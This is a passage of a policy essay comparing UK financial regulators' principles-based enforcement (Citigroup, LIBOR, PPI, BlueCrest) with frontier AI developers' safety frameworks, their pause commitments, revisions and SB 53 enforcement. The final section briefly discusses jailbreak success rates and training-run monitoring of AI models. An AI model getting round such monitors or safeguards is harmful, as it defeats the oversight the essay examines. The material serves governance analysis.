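The interpretation and compliance paradoxes together explain how guidance can turn a principle back into a rule. Suppose the FCA, having dropped the yearly product review for insurers, publishes a case study praising an insurer that still does one. A cautious competitor copies that insurer, and a consultant builds the yearly cycle into a template that 30 other firms buy. Supervisors get used to the yearly cycle and start asking firms with longer ones to explain why. After a few years, 12 months is the rule in practice again.

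Compliance would be easy to check again, but nobody would have decided to restore the rule. The FSA had to consult publicly and weigh costs against benefits before making a formal rule, and Black warned that guidance could become "rule-based regulation by the back door" without those steps. An insurer with a good reason for an 18-month cycle would also find it hard to challenge a requirement that was not a formal rule.

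Consultants played this part in Treating Customers Fairly. Black found a sizeable industry selling firms similar systems, and reported anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the most expensive ones. She had no detailed research on how firms then used them. Gilad later found that firms had arrived at much the same spreadsheet, although the FSA had not prescribed it, which fits Black's expectation.

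The ethics paradox makes a firm's good faith harder to check. Suppose a bank earns £600,000 a year from a fee that may or may not be fair. Its compliance staff estimate a 10 per cent chance that supervisors will object this year, which would cost the bank £3m in refunds, a fine and bad publicity. The expected cost is £300,000, so the bank keeps the fee. If the file records only that staff considered the fee defensible, a checker cannot tell whether they believed it or were betting that nobody would object. Firms can make the same calculation about a detailed rule, but with a principle they have a plausible interpretation to put in the file. Black notes that leading consultants recommended such trade-offs between risk and cost, and is unsure how much principles worsen a problem that also exists under detailed rules.

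### Who takes part, and what they leave on record

A firm that talks to its supervisor every month has more influence over what "fairly" means than one that never does. Under the FSA's risk-based system, small and low-priority firms had no supervisor of their own and sent their questions to a call centre. They relied more on published guidance, which larger firms and their trade associations had helped to write. Black warned that narrow self-interest could come to dominate this process, and that trade associations might end up helping to set the standards they were supposed to lobby about.

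Customers seldom take part in settling what a principle means. Fairbanking (2023) partly filled this gap for the Consumer Duty by asking 1,168 consumers what firms should do when they find that customers have suffered poor outcomes. Such a survey can show a firm what people prefer, but customers are still absent when the firm and its supervisor discuss a particular product.

Unequal access does not prove that large firms captured the regulator, that is, got it to serve their interests. The FSA played down mis-selling in its speeches, which suggests that it adapted its message to its audience. But it also gave most large and medium-sized firms a failing assessment in 2008 and kept rejecting their preferred measure, customer satisfaction. It probably gave way more on how it described the problem than on what it expected of firms.

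Unrecorded understandings are a more serious obstacle to checking. Supervisors may develop views on how to apply a principle without publishing them. They may also keep poor records, as they did when supervising Northern Rock. If an insurer claims that a supervisor approved its 20-month interval by telephone, and neither side took notes, nobody can later check whether the insurer complied with what they agreed. A short note of the question, the answer and the reasons would prevent this. Publishing the notes without names would also help other firms, though some might then be less frank with supervisors.

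Records also matter when firms complain that regulators judge with hindsight. The FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), ordered firms to review personal pensions they had mis-sold over several years, relying on broadly worded requirements to know the customer and give suitable advice. Firms objected that no regulator had acted while the sales were going on, but the SIB had enough political support to insist. The objection would be strong if supervisors had examined the sales and accepted them, but much weaker if they had not looked, because the duty to give suitable advice applied throughout.

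Black distinguishes certainty about what a principle means from predictability about how the regulator will respond. A firm can accept some uncertainty about meaning if it knows that the regulator will respect a careful and reasonable interpretation. In 2007 the FSA proposed to ask whether a reasonable firm that had thought about the question would have realised the risks. Black doubted that this would give firms enough confidence to try different methods. She saw a strong case for formally protecting firms that had taken all reasonable steps to interpret and apply the Principles in good faith, by giving them a defence. The main evidence would then be the firm's reasoning at the time, much as the SEC staff wanted for accounting judgments.

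### What the regulator learns from talking

Regulators also learn things from talking to firms that they could not learn by drafting rules and waiting for breaches. An official writing a rule on review intervals would probably not know that rejected medical claims are the warning sign for annual travel policies. The insurer has the claims data, and the supervisor learns this by asking why a review every 20 months is enough.

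The FSA used Treating Customers Fairly to examine how firms designed products. Regulators had previously concentrated mostly on sales and advice. Because the FSA supervised many firms, it could also tell each one about good and poor practice at the others.

For firms and supervisors to settle what a principle means, firms have to volunteer awkward information, and they will stop if every admission leads to a penalty. The regulator has to give clear answers and stand by them. Black called these mutual obligations "rules of engagement", and in 2007 she thought it far from clear that either the industry or the FSA had begun to work them out.

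Supervisors also need to be able to judge whether an unusual method suits a particular firm, even though it is easier to ask why it differs from other firms' methods. According to Black, firms found the FSA's policy staff much more willing to discuss such questions than its supervisors and enforcement staff, the people they dealt with when it mattered.

Many firms were not ready for these discussions either. In a PwC survey that Black cites, 30 per cent of financial institutions said that their boards did not fully understand or accept the compliance role, and that this was a significant hurdle. More than 40 per cent said their systems for managing operational risks, including legal and compliance risks, were much less developed than their systems for market or credit risk.

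Dialogue suits firms that know what the regulator wants and are inclined to do it. Black, following the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, thinks precise rules work better for firms that neither know nor care. An inspector can tell such a firm that its fire doors have to be a certain size, which leaves little to argue about, whereas the firm can keep disputing the inspector's reading of "a safe system of work".

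## How firms have been penalised for breaching a principle

When a firm and its regulator cannot agree on what a principle requires, the regulator can impose a penalty, and the firm must then accept it or ask a tribunal to decide. In 1999 the FSA's chairman, Howard Davies, assured an association of investment banks that the FSA would rarely impose penalties based on a Principle alone. In June 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, withdrew that assurance and said the FSA intended to bring more such cases. Black and colleagues point out that the FSA had often relied on the Principles alone between 1999 and 2006, though they give no count.

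### Citigroup's 18 seconds

The FSA's *Final Notice* (2005) to the American bank Citigroup concerns one morning's trading in European government bonds. Dealers traded these bonds on an electronic platform called MTS, which required its market makers to display firm prices for part of each day. In July 2004 Citigroup traders in London noticed that the total quantity they could trade at these prices had become very large. They adapted the bank's software to accept every displayed price at once, so that they could sell a huge quantity of bonds at close to the market price.

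On 2 August the traders spent 77 minutes buying bond futures, contracts whose price closely tracks that of the bonds. They then sent 188 sell orders to MTS in 18 seconds and sold €11.3bn of bonds, nearly a normal day's trading on the platform. They sold far more than they needed to, partly because they had assumed that 20 to 30 per cent of the orders would fail. An hour later they bought back €3.8bn, some of it at lower prices. They made about £10m. In the 119 bonds they had targeted, the amount on offer fell from €12.4bn to €195m within ten minutes, and some dealers stayed away for up to three days.

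The FSA then had to say what standard of conduct applied at the time. MTS did not cap rapid trading until two days later, when it set a limit of €1bn in any two minutes or a fifth of recent average trading, whichever was greater. It dropped the cap in September. The FSA relied instead on Principle 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence, and Principle 3, which requires reasonable care in organising and controlling the business.

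Some of the evidence against Citigroup was easy to check. A senior manager had approved a position equivalent to 25,000 to 40,000 futures contracts, but the traders bought the equivalent of 55,000. The bank's compliance, legal and independent risk staff did not consider the plan before the trade. The FSA concluded that Citigroup had been careless but had not acted deliberately or recklessly. It took away the profit of £9,960,860 and added a penalty of £4m.

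A firm in a case like this receives a warning notice with the proposed penalty and can reply. If the firm contests the case, the Regulatory Decisions Committee, which is separate from the investigators, decides whether to issue a decision notice. The firm then has 28 days to refer that notice to a tribunal. If it does not, the regulator issues a final notice and usually publishes it. Citigroup received its decision notice on 23 June 2005 and its final notice five days later, so no tribunal examined the FSA's reading of the Principles.

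### What a firm should have foreseen

The FSA accepted that it would be unfair to penalise a firm for conduct the firm could not have known was wrong. Tiner said in his 2006 speech that it must be possible to predict, at the time of the conduct, whether it would breach a Principle, though the firm need not have known that it was in breach. This standard became the reasonable-firm test that the FSA proposed in 2007. The FSA's Handbook also required it to show that the firm was at fault, so a bad result alone did not prove a breach.

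In the Citigroup notice, the FSA said the disruption was foreseeable given the ordinary volume of trading on MTS and the amount on offer there. The traders had those figures, since their plan depended on adding up the prices on offer. A colleague's email from July had listed the possible effects, including costs for competitors and smaller dealers leaving the market. But he did not take part in the trade, and some of those who did had either not seen the email or disagreed with it.

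A firm could foresee the disruption without foreseeing that causing it would breach a Principle. The dealers on the other side were professionals who had chosen a platform that required them to display firm prices, and the FSA accepted that they could be expected to understand that commitment. According to the Birmingham Post's *FSA fines Citigroup £13.96m*, the bank regretted the trade but maintained that it had broken no market conduct rules. Varma, in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, argued that the FSA lacked either the evidence or the courage to allege manipulation, and penalised the bank anyway under requirements that had no bearing on the case. Black and colleagues criticised the notice for turning a duty of care into a duty not to disrupt orderly markets, which the FSA might have struggled to get through a public consultation.

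Other bodies reached different conclusions about the same morning's trading. German prosecutors dropped the matter in March 2005, and in June the futures exchange Eurex cleared Citigroup of breaching its general principles, according to Euromoney's *Strong medicine from Dr Evil*. Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005) records that in October the appeals board of MTS found that the bank had violated one of the platform's general conduct rules. Eurex was judging the purchase of futures and MTS was judging the sale of bonds, which explains some of the difference. But a bank that asked in July 2004 whether the plan was acceptable could probably have found competent people to argue either side.

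The objection is weaker against the findings on internal control, because any trading desk would expect to have an agreed limit on a trade of this size and to tell its risk department about it.

### Legal & General at the tribunal

The insurer Legal & General contested its penalty, and its case shows how a tribunal tests the evidence. The case did not rest on a Principle alone, since the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal (2005) describes the charges as rule breaches. The company had sold endowment mortgages, in which the borrower pays into an investment policy meant to grow enough to repay the loan, though it may fall short. According to MPA's *FSA to give thought to its case handling following L&G judgement*, the FSA's central case was that defective procedures for selling these policies to 41,000 "low risk" customers between 1997 and 1999 had led to significant mis-selling.

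The tribunal agreed that the procedures were defective. According to Professional Adviser's *Endowment row tribunal knocks both L&G and FSA*, it also found some mis-selling but did not accept that the sample of sales showed a problem widespread enough to justify the £1.1m penalty. In May 2005 it cut the penalty to £575,000.

A checker can find gaps in a sales manual by reading it, but counting mis-sales requires judging whether each customer in a sample should have bought the policy, then scaling up the result. Suppose reviewers decide that 20 of 100 sampled files were mis-sales, which suggests 8,200 cases among 41,000 customers. If a tribunal accepts only eight of the 20, the estimate falls to 3,280, and the case for a large penalty weakens.

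The tribunal thought Legal & General was justified in feeling aggrieved by how the FSA's committee had reached its decision, according to Professional Adviser's *Tribunal halves L&G endowment fine*. But it did not order the FSA to pay the company's legal costs, which The Lawyer's *L&G's £1.1m FSA fine is cut in half at tribunal* puts at £2m. The halved fine and legal costs therefore came to about £2.6m, compared with the original penalty of £1.1m.

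Later in 2005 the FSA introduced a fixed discount for firms that settle early, which made contesting a case even less attractive. The usual discount is 30 per cent, as in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) to Citigroup for breaches of Principle 2 and a market abuse regulation. The bank paid £12.6m instead of about £17.9m.

### LIBOR and foreign exchange

Principles are most useful to a regulator when no specific rule applies. LIBOR was an average interest rate used to set payments on a vast number of loans and derivatives. Each day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. Submitting a rate was not a regulated activity, and no specific FSA rule set out how to do it.

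Sixteen banks submitted rates for US dollar LIBOR, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest. Suppose a trader holds contracts under which the bank receives three months' interest at LIBOR on £10bn. If LIBOR rises by 0.01 of a percentage point, the bank gains £250,000. One of the middle eight banks can cause that rise by increasing its own submission by 0.08 of a percentage point, provided it stays among the eight.

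In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5m, reduced from £85m for early settlement, for misconduct in its submissions to benchmark interest rates such as LIBOR. Traders had repeatedly asked the colleagues who made the submissions for rates that would help their positions, including at least 173 requests about US dollar LIBOR. During the financial crisis the bank also submitted rates that were too low, because it worried that high ones would make it look weak. The FSA relied on Principle 5, which requires proper standards of market conduct, along with Principles 2 and 3. It could apply them because the submissions were connected with the bank's regulated business.

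The foreseeability test is easy to satisfy in the LIBOR cases. A submission was supposed to be the bank's honest estimate of its borrowing costs, and an employee who adjusted it to suit a trader could hardly have thought that was proper. The FSA also had the traders' emails and messages, so it had little to prove by inference. In 2013 submitting to LIBOR became a regulated activity with its own rules.

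In November 2014 the FCA fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, RBS and UBS a total of £1.1bn over their foreign exchange trading, although buying and selling currency for immediate delivery was not a regulated activity. It found that between 2008 and October 2013 traders had shared confidential information about clients' orders with rivals in chat rooms and had tried to influence benchmark rates. It charged the banks only under Principle 3, for failing to control the business. It therefore had to show that a careful bank would have noticed and stopped what its traders were doing, but did not have to prove each attempt at manipulation.

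By the second half of 2012, the banks had a published example of the same kind of failure in LIBOR, and the FCA criticised them for not learning from it. That criticism is reasonable for the last year or so of the conduct, but the argument that they breached Principle 3 in 2008 has to rest on the principle's wording and what banks already knew about supervising traders.

### Payment protection insurance

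In 2011 the High Court considered whether a Principle can require more of a firm that has followed every specific rule covering a sale. The case arose from payment protection insurance (PPI), which banks had sold widely alongside loans. In the year to March 2009 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' disputes with financial firms, upheld 89 per cent of the PPI complaints it received. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle such complaints, through new provisions in its Handbook and an open letter listing common failings in past sales. It based some of these failings on the Principles.

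The British Bankers' Association asked the court to strike this down. It argued that the Principles could not lead to compensation, since customers had no right to sue over them. Its other main argument was that a firm that had obeyed the FSA's detailed rules for insurance sales could not owe customers more under the general Principles on the same subject.

An example shows what the banks had at stake. A customer borrows £10,000 for five years and pays a single PPI premium of £2,000. The salesman praises the policy, hands over a written summary containing all the required information, and says it is important to read it. He does not mention that the insurer refunds only a small part of the premium if the customer cancels early. A year later the customer refinances the loan and gets back £600, although four-fifths of the cover, worth £1,600 of the premium, is unused. The detailed rule for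 face-to-face sales required the summary and the spoken reminder, but did not cover whether the sales talk was balanced. Principle 7, however, requires communication to be clear, fair and not misleading.

Ouseley (2011) rejected the banks' case in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*. He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm that complies with a rule may still have other duties. In his view, a Principle contradicts a rule only if it requires something the rule forbids, or forbids something the rule requires. Requiring a fair sales talk as well as a written summary therefore did not contradict the rules. He noted that the industry had not wanted a code covering every circumstance, and that firms could get around such a code.

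He was also persuaded by the gaps that the banks' argument would leave. An FSA official gave the example of selling PPI to someone who the seller knows can never claim on it. No rule on insurance sales specifically prohibited this, though she accepted that it might breach some of them in particular circumstances. The banks replied that Principle 1, on integrity, would cover the case. Ouseley thought that if Principle 1 could apply so broadly, there was little reason why the other Principles should not apply too.

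The ruling was about how the legislation and the Handbook fit together. The banks did not pursue an argument based on legal certainty, so the court did not decide whether they could have foreseen the FSA's interpretation when they made the sales. Brown objected in *Precedent set for how 'priciples-based' regulation* that the FSA had applied the Principles retrospectively. The FSA answered that the Principles had applied to PPI since it took over insurance regulation in 2005, and that it had told firms in 2004 to supplement the detailed rules with their own thinking about fairness.

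Ouseley also doubted that the problem arose often. The Ombudsman's lawyer knew of no case in which the Ombudsman had found that a firm complied with the specific rules but still upheld the complaint on the Principles alone. The decisions Ouseley saw did not settle the point, because they did not separate the rules from the Principles. He held that the Ombudsman may uphold such a complaint, and may even prefer a Principle to a conflicting rule if that is fair and reasonable, but must explain that it is doing so. Otherwise, readers cannot tell which requirement the firm failed to meet.

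The banks accepted the judgment the following month. By then, customers had made more than 1.5 million PPI complaints, according to the FSA. Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gives an estimate of £1.1bn to £3.2bn for the cost of the FSA's measures to the industry. Firms repaid more than £38bn from 2011 onwards, according to later FCA figures. The estimate covered only the FSA's new measures, whereas the repayments include money for complaints that firms would have had to uphold anyway, and for others that followed a 2014 Supreme Court judgment on undisclosed commission. The FCA's August 2019 deadline also prompted a rush of claims.

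### Who can bring a case, and how late it comes

Customers can sue a firm for losses caused by a breach of most of the regulator's rules, but not by a breach of a Principle. The FSA explained in 1998 that it wanted to interpret the Principles consistently with the rest of its rules, and feared that their meaning would instead be decided through private lawsuits. It later put a version of part of Principle 7 into its insurance rules so that customers could sue over it, but that version only required firms to take "reasonable steps" to communicate clearly. Mr Justice Ouseley accepted that the FSA had added those words because the rule could lead to lawsuits. The FCA also chose not to let customers sue for breaches of the Consumer Duty.

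Customers can still complain to the Ombudsman, but courts seldom have to decide what a Principle means. Firms get a discount on their penalty if they settle, and settled cases do not go to a tribunal. The FCA's dispute with BlueCrest, a hedge fund manager, is a rare exception. Between 2011 and 2015 BlueCrest moved many of its traders from a fund for outside investors to one for its own partners and staff. In December 2021 the FCA decided that BlueCrest had not managed this conflict of interest fairly, as Principle 8 requires. It proposed a penalty of £40.8m and compensation for investors of about $700m. BlueCrest took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which now hears such challenges.

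The parties then argued for years over whether the FCA could order the compensation under a general power over authorised firms. BlueCrest argued that it could do so only if investors had a loss they could sue for, but the Court of Appeal sided with the FCA in October 2024. For the Principles, this decision is almost as important as the PPI ruling, because investors cannot sue over Principle 8. The court left the tribunal to decide whether BlueCrest had treated its investors unfairly.

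| Firm | Requirement | Conduct | Penalty | Time from first conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Principles 2 and 3 | August 2004 | £14m, June 2005 | 11 months |
| Legal & General | Rules on sales | 1997–1999 | £575,000, May 2005 | About 8 years |
| Barclays (LIBOR) | Principles 2, 3 and 5 | 2005–2009 | £59.5m, June 2012 | Over 7 years |
| Five banks (foreign exchange) | Principle 3 | 2008–2013 | £1.1bn, November 2014 | Nearly 7 years |
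| BlueCrest | Principle 8 | 2011–2015 | £40.8m proposed, December 2021 | About 10 years |

Long delays make the foreseeability test harder to apply. Someone deciding a case in 2021 has to work out what a careful fund manager would have thought in 2011, after a decade in which attitudes to conflicts of interest may have become stricter. Citigroup's case was quick because everything happened in one morning and the platform had recorded it. The Consumer Duty began to apply in July 2023, so if its cases take as long as most of those in the table, penalties for conduct in its first year may not come until about 2030.

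### Rule-making by enforcement

When the FSA said in a penalty notice that a Principle required something, other firms treated it as a new rule. Critics call this rule-making by enforcement because a notice, like informal guidance, could in effect create a requirement without the consultation that a formal rule needed.

Black and colleagues give two examples besides Citigroup. The FSA penalised Deutsche Bank for breaching rules on supporting the price of newly issued securities. Those rules did not apply to the deal, but the FSA held the bank to them because it had an internal policy of following them. A firm could conclude from this that it is safer not to adopt a higher standard than required. In its case against the building society Nationwide, the FSA relied on a report about information security that it had never issued as formal guidance. If the Principles were going to be interpreted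 mainly through enforcement, Black and colleagues thought outsiders such as the FSA's Consumer Panel should perhaps be able to submit their own interpretations.

In 2010 the FSA replied to the banks that the Principles were obligations in their own right and that firms had known about them all along. If it could not enforce them, it would have to write more prescriptive rules, which would leave firms less freedom to choose their own methods. It had also told a parliamentary committee in 1999 when it would want to enforce a Principle:

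- when conduct clearly violates the Principle, whatever the detailed rules require;
- when it closely resembles a breach of a detailed rule and offends the rule's spirit;
- when a firm breaches detailed rules so often that this points to a wider failing.

Barclays falls easily within the first of these. The case strongly supports the FSA's reply, because the alternative was to let the bank off on the ground that no rule prohibited false submissions. The charge is also fairly weak against the PPI measures, since the FSA consulted on them twice before publishing them, although they applied to sales that banks had already made.

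The Citigroup fine is the best example for the critics. The trade was new, no detailed rule came close to covering it, and experienced people disagreed about whether it was wrong. A trader at another bank who read the notice would have learned that taking every price on MTS at once was careless, but not whether taking half of them would also be careless. GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine* found that the notice did little to clear up the ambiguity around the trade.

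Detailed rules eventually covered more of this area. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the FCA fined the same Citigroup company £27.8m over its trading controls, citing Principles 2 and 3 and a specific rule on trading systems. The regulator can use the rule to show what the firm should have had in place, and the Principles to cover anything the rule does not.

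## What frontier AI safety frameworks promise, and which laws hold developers to them

A frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, so it can change a commitment that has become inconvenient, whereas Citigroup and Barclays could not change the FSA Principles they breached and companies cannot change accounting standards. A law that punishes a developer for breaking its commitments also gives it a reason to make fewer of them.

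Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had done so and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

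### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks name the risks they cover, set capability thresholds, describe safeguards, and set out who decides and when to pause. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has all of these parts, and the company was still applying it to new models in September 2026.

OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of better models. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation. Each company chooses its own list, and few explain what they leave out. Cohere, an exception, says it excludes the risk of models acting autonomously because it considers the research immature.

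OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not state what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company generally does not specify how sure it has to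 be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming one. A company can also change these arrangements without changing the text of its framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in other teams, so no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

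OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. This commitment first mattered in August 2026, when the company thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training models with rewards) on the company's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and tests. The promise does not define "development", so people can disagree about whether the smaller runs were consistent with it.

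### Rules, principles and discretion

Frameworks contain rules, principles, and a third kind of clause, rare in accounting standards, that describes something the company may do. The company complies with such a clause whether or not it does the thing described.

| Developer and date | Commitment | Form | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, as scored in 2025 | Test models every three months, or when performance has risen sixfold | Rule | Dates and results of the tests |
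| Anthropic, May 2025 | Tell a US government body if a model needs more than its second tier of protection | Rule | The company's assessment and the notice |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Principle | Evidence on the safeguards and a view of how much risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Treat a model as critical if it is "substantially accelerating" AI progress | Principle | Internal records of progress and a view of what is substantial |
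| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Discretion | Nothing, since either choice complies |
| xAI, August 2025 | "May notify" law enforcement | Discretion | Nothing, since either choice complies |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Naver's testing interval is as easy to check as the FCA's old requirement for a yearly product review, if someone can see the test records. Anthropic's rule depends on the company's own prior judgment of how much protection a model needs.

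OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but word it differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

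Suppose a generational improvement took a developer ten months in 2024 and now takes six, which is about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's threshold would require two months, so the developer falls well short. Under Google DeepMind's wording, one reviewer could call the change substantial and another could call it ordinary progress. The earlier version of the clause gave "2x" as an example and 2020 to 2024 as the baseline, but Google DeepMind removed both. Those details would have helped the reviewers agree that this case probably fell short.

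OpenAI's figure also leaves some judgments open, since a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could describe a new model as a minor update, much as a lessee could find reasons to use a higher discount rate. The figure may also fit its purpose poorly, because a developer whose research had become four times as fast would still be below it. OpenAI's lower threshold in the same area, High, has no number and compares the model to a capable engineer assisting each researcher. For either company, the evidence consists of training dates and test results for models that outsiders may never see.

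### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and her co-authors assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has defined the most risk it will accept in each area. A researcher scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, supporting each score with quotations and reasons, and two others reviewed the scores. The totals are weighted averages of these scores.

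Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent. This weakens the argument that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one company has already published each of them. However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on those promises.

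Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Four of the twelve companies scored 50 per cent on their commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Although a few developers quantify how dangerous a model has become, none sets a measurable target for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's restrictions), and no company scored above 10 per cent on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account.

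The scores are based on what companies wrote, so a company can score well while breaking detailed promises, and a careful one can score badly because it publishes little. Companies also get credit simply for making a commitment, even if, for example, they set a threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. Since the researchers marked "may" below "will", a high score partly reflects how closely a framework resembles a set of rules. They acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment, and that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ratings site AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

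The study is also out of date for the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and it came before OpenAI's new 2026 commitments.

### How developers change the text

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In February 2025 xAI had committed to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing, and notification had become optional. It had also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

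The earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions and listed the evidence it would use to monitor released models. Version 3.0 removed both. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for many of these changes. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company dropped a commitment because it proved unworkable or because the company wanted more freedom.

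Anthropic did explain its change. Its earlier policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, even if that meant pausing alone. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models and a published plan of safety goals.

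Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe. It also said that no company could achieve the strongest security in its old policy without help from governments, and that its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. The testing problem matters most for checkability, because the company found that the evidence could leave a model in a grey area between safe and dangerous, even though the old thresholds looked like rules.

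The weakness of the new promise is that it lapses when it would be hardest to keep. Leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may rarely apply. A conditional promise that a company keeps may still be worth more than an absolute one that it abandons under pressure, and Anthropic at least announced the change before a particular model publicly forced it to choose whether to keep the old promise.

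Other developers have also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports a further condition, that overall risk must not increase. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that in similar circumstances the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Google DeepMind allows itself to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

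Developers reason that if a criminal can already get the same help from an unprotected rival model, holding back another model prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if one company lowers its safeguards and a second follows, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own. The clause also requires a developer to judge a rival's safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own and has a commercial interest in finding weak.

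OpenAI may be moving towards more precise commitments. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and described several new requirements. Staff must monitor all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

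Someone with access to the logs could check these times far more easily than whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised a risk. But OpenAI set the times out in a company post, which it can replace without revising the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices. It called full safety cases an aspiration for now. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards by stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release.

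### What the laws add

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The law lists the subjects a framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards and the company's internal use of its models, but lets the company decide what to promise on each.

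A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This rules out unannounced revisions like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025, but the law does not require the reasons to be sound. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

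A developer that promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months breaks its framework and faces a penalty if it misses one test, while a competitor that promises to test "as appropriate" probably breaks nothing by testing once a year. The FSA gave firms a similar reason not to promise more than they had to when it held Deutsche Bank to a policy the bank had adopted voluntarily. Publicity gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and groups such as SaferAI can see which companies have promised less.

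Some companies now publish a compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's requirements. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and SaferAI considered it less comprehensive than Anthropic's main policy. California may be able to penalise a company only for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a commitment that appears only in the main policy could be harder to enforce. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may partly make up for this.

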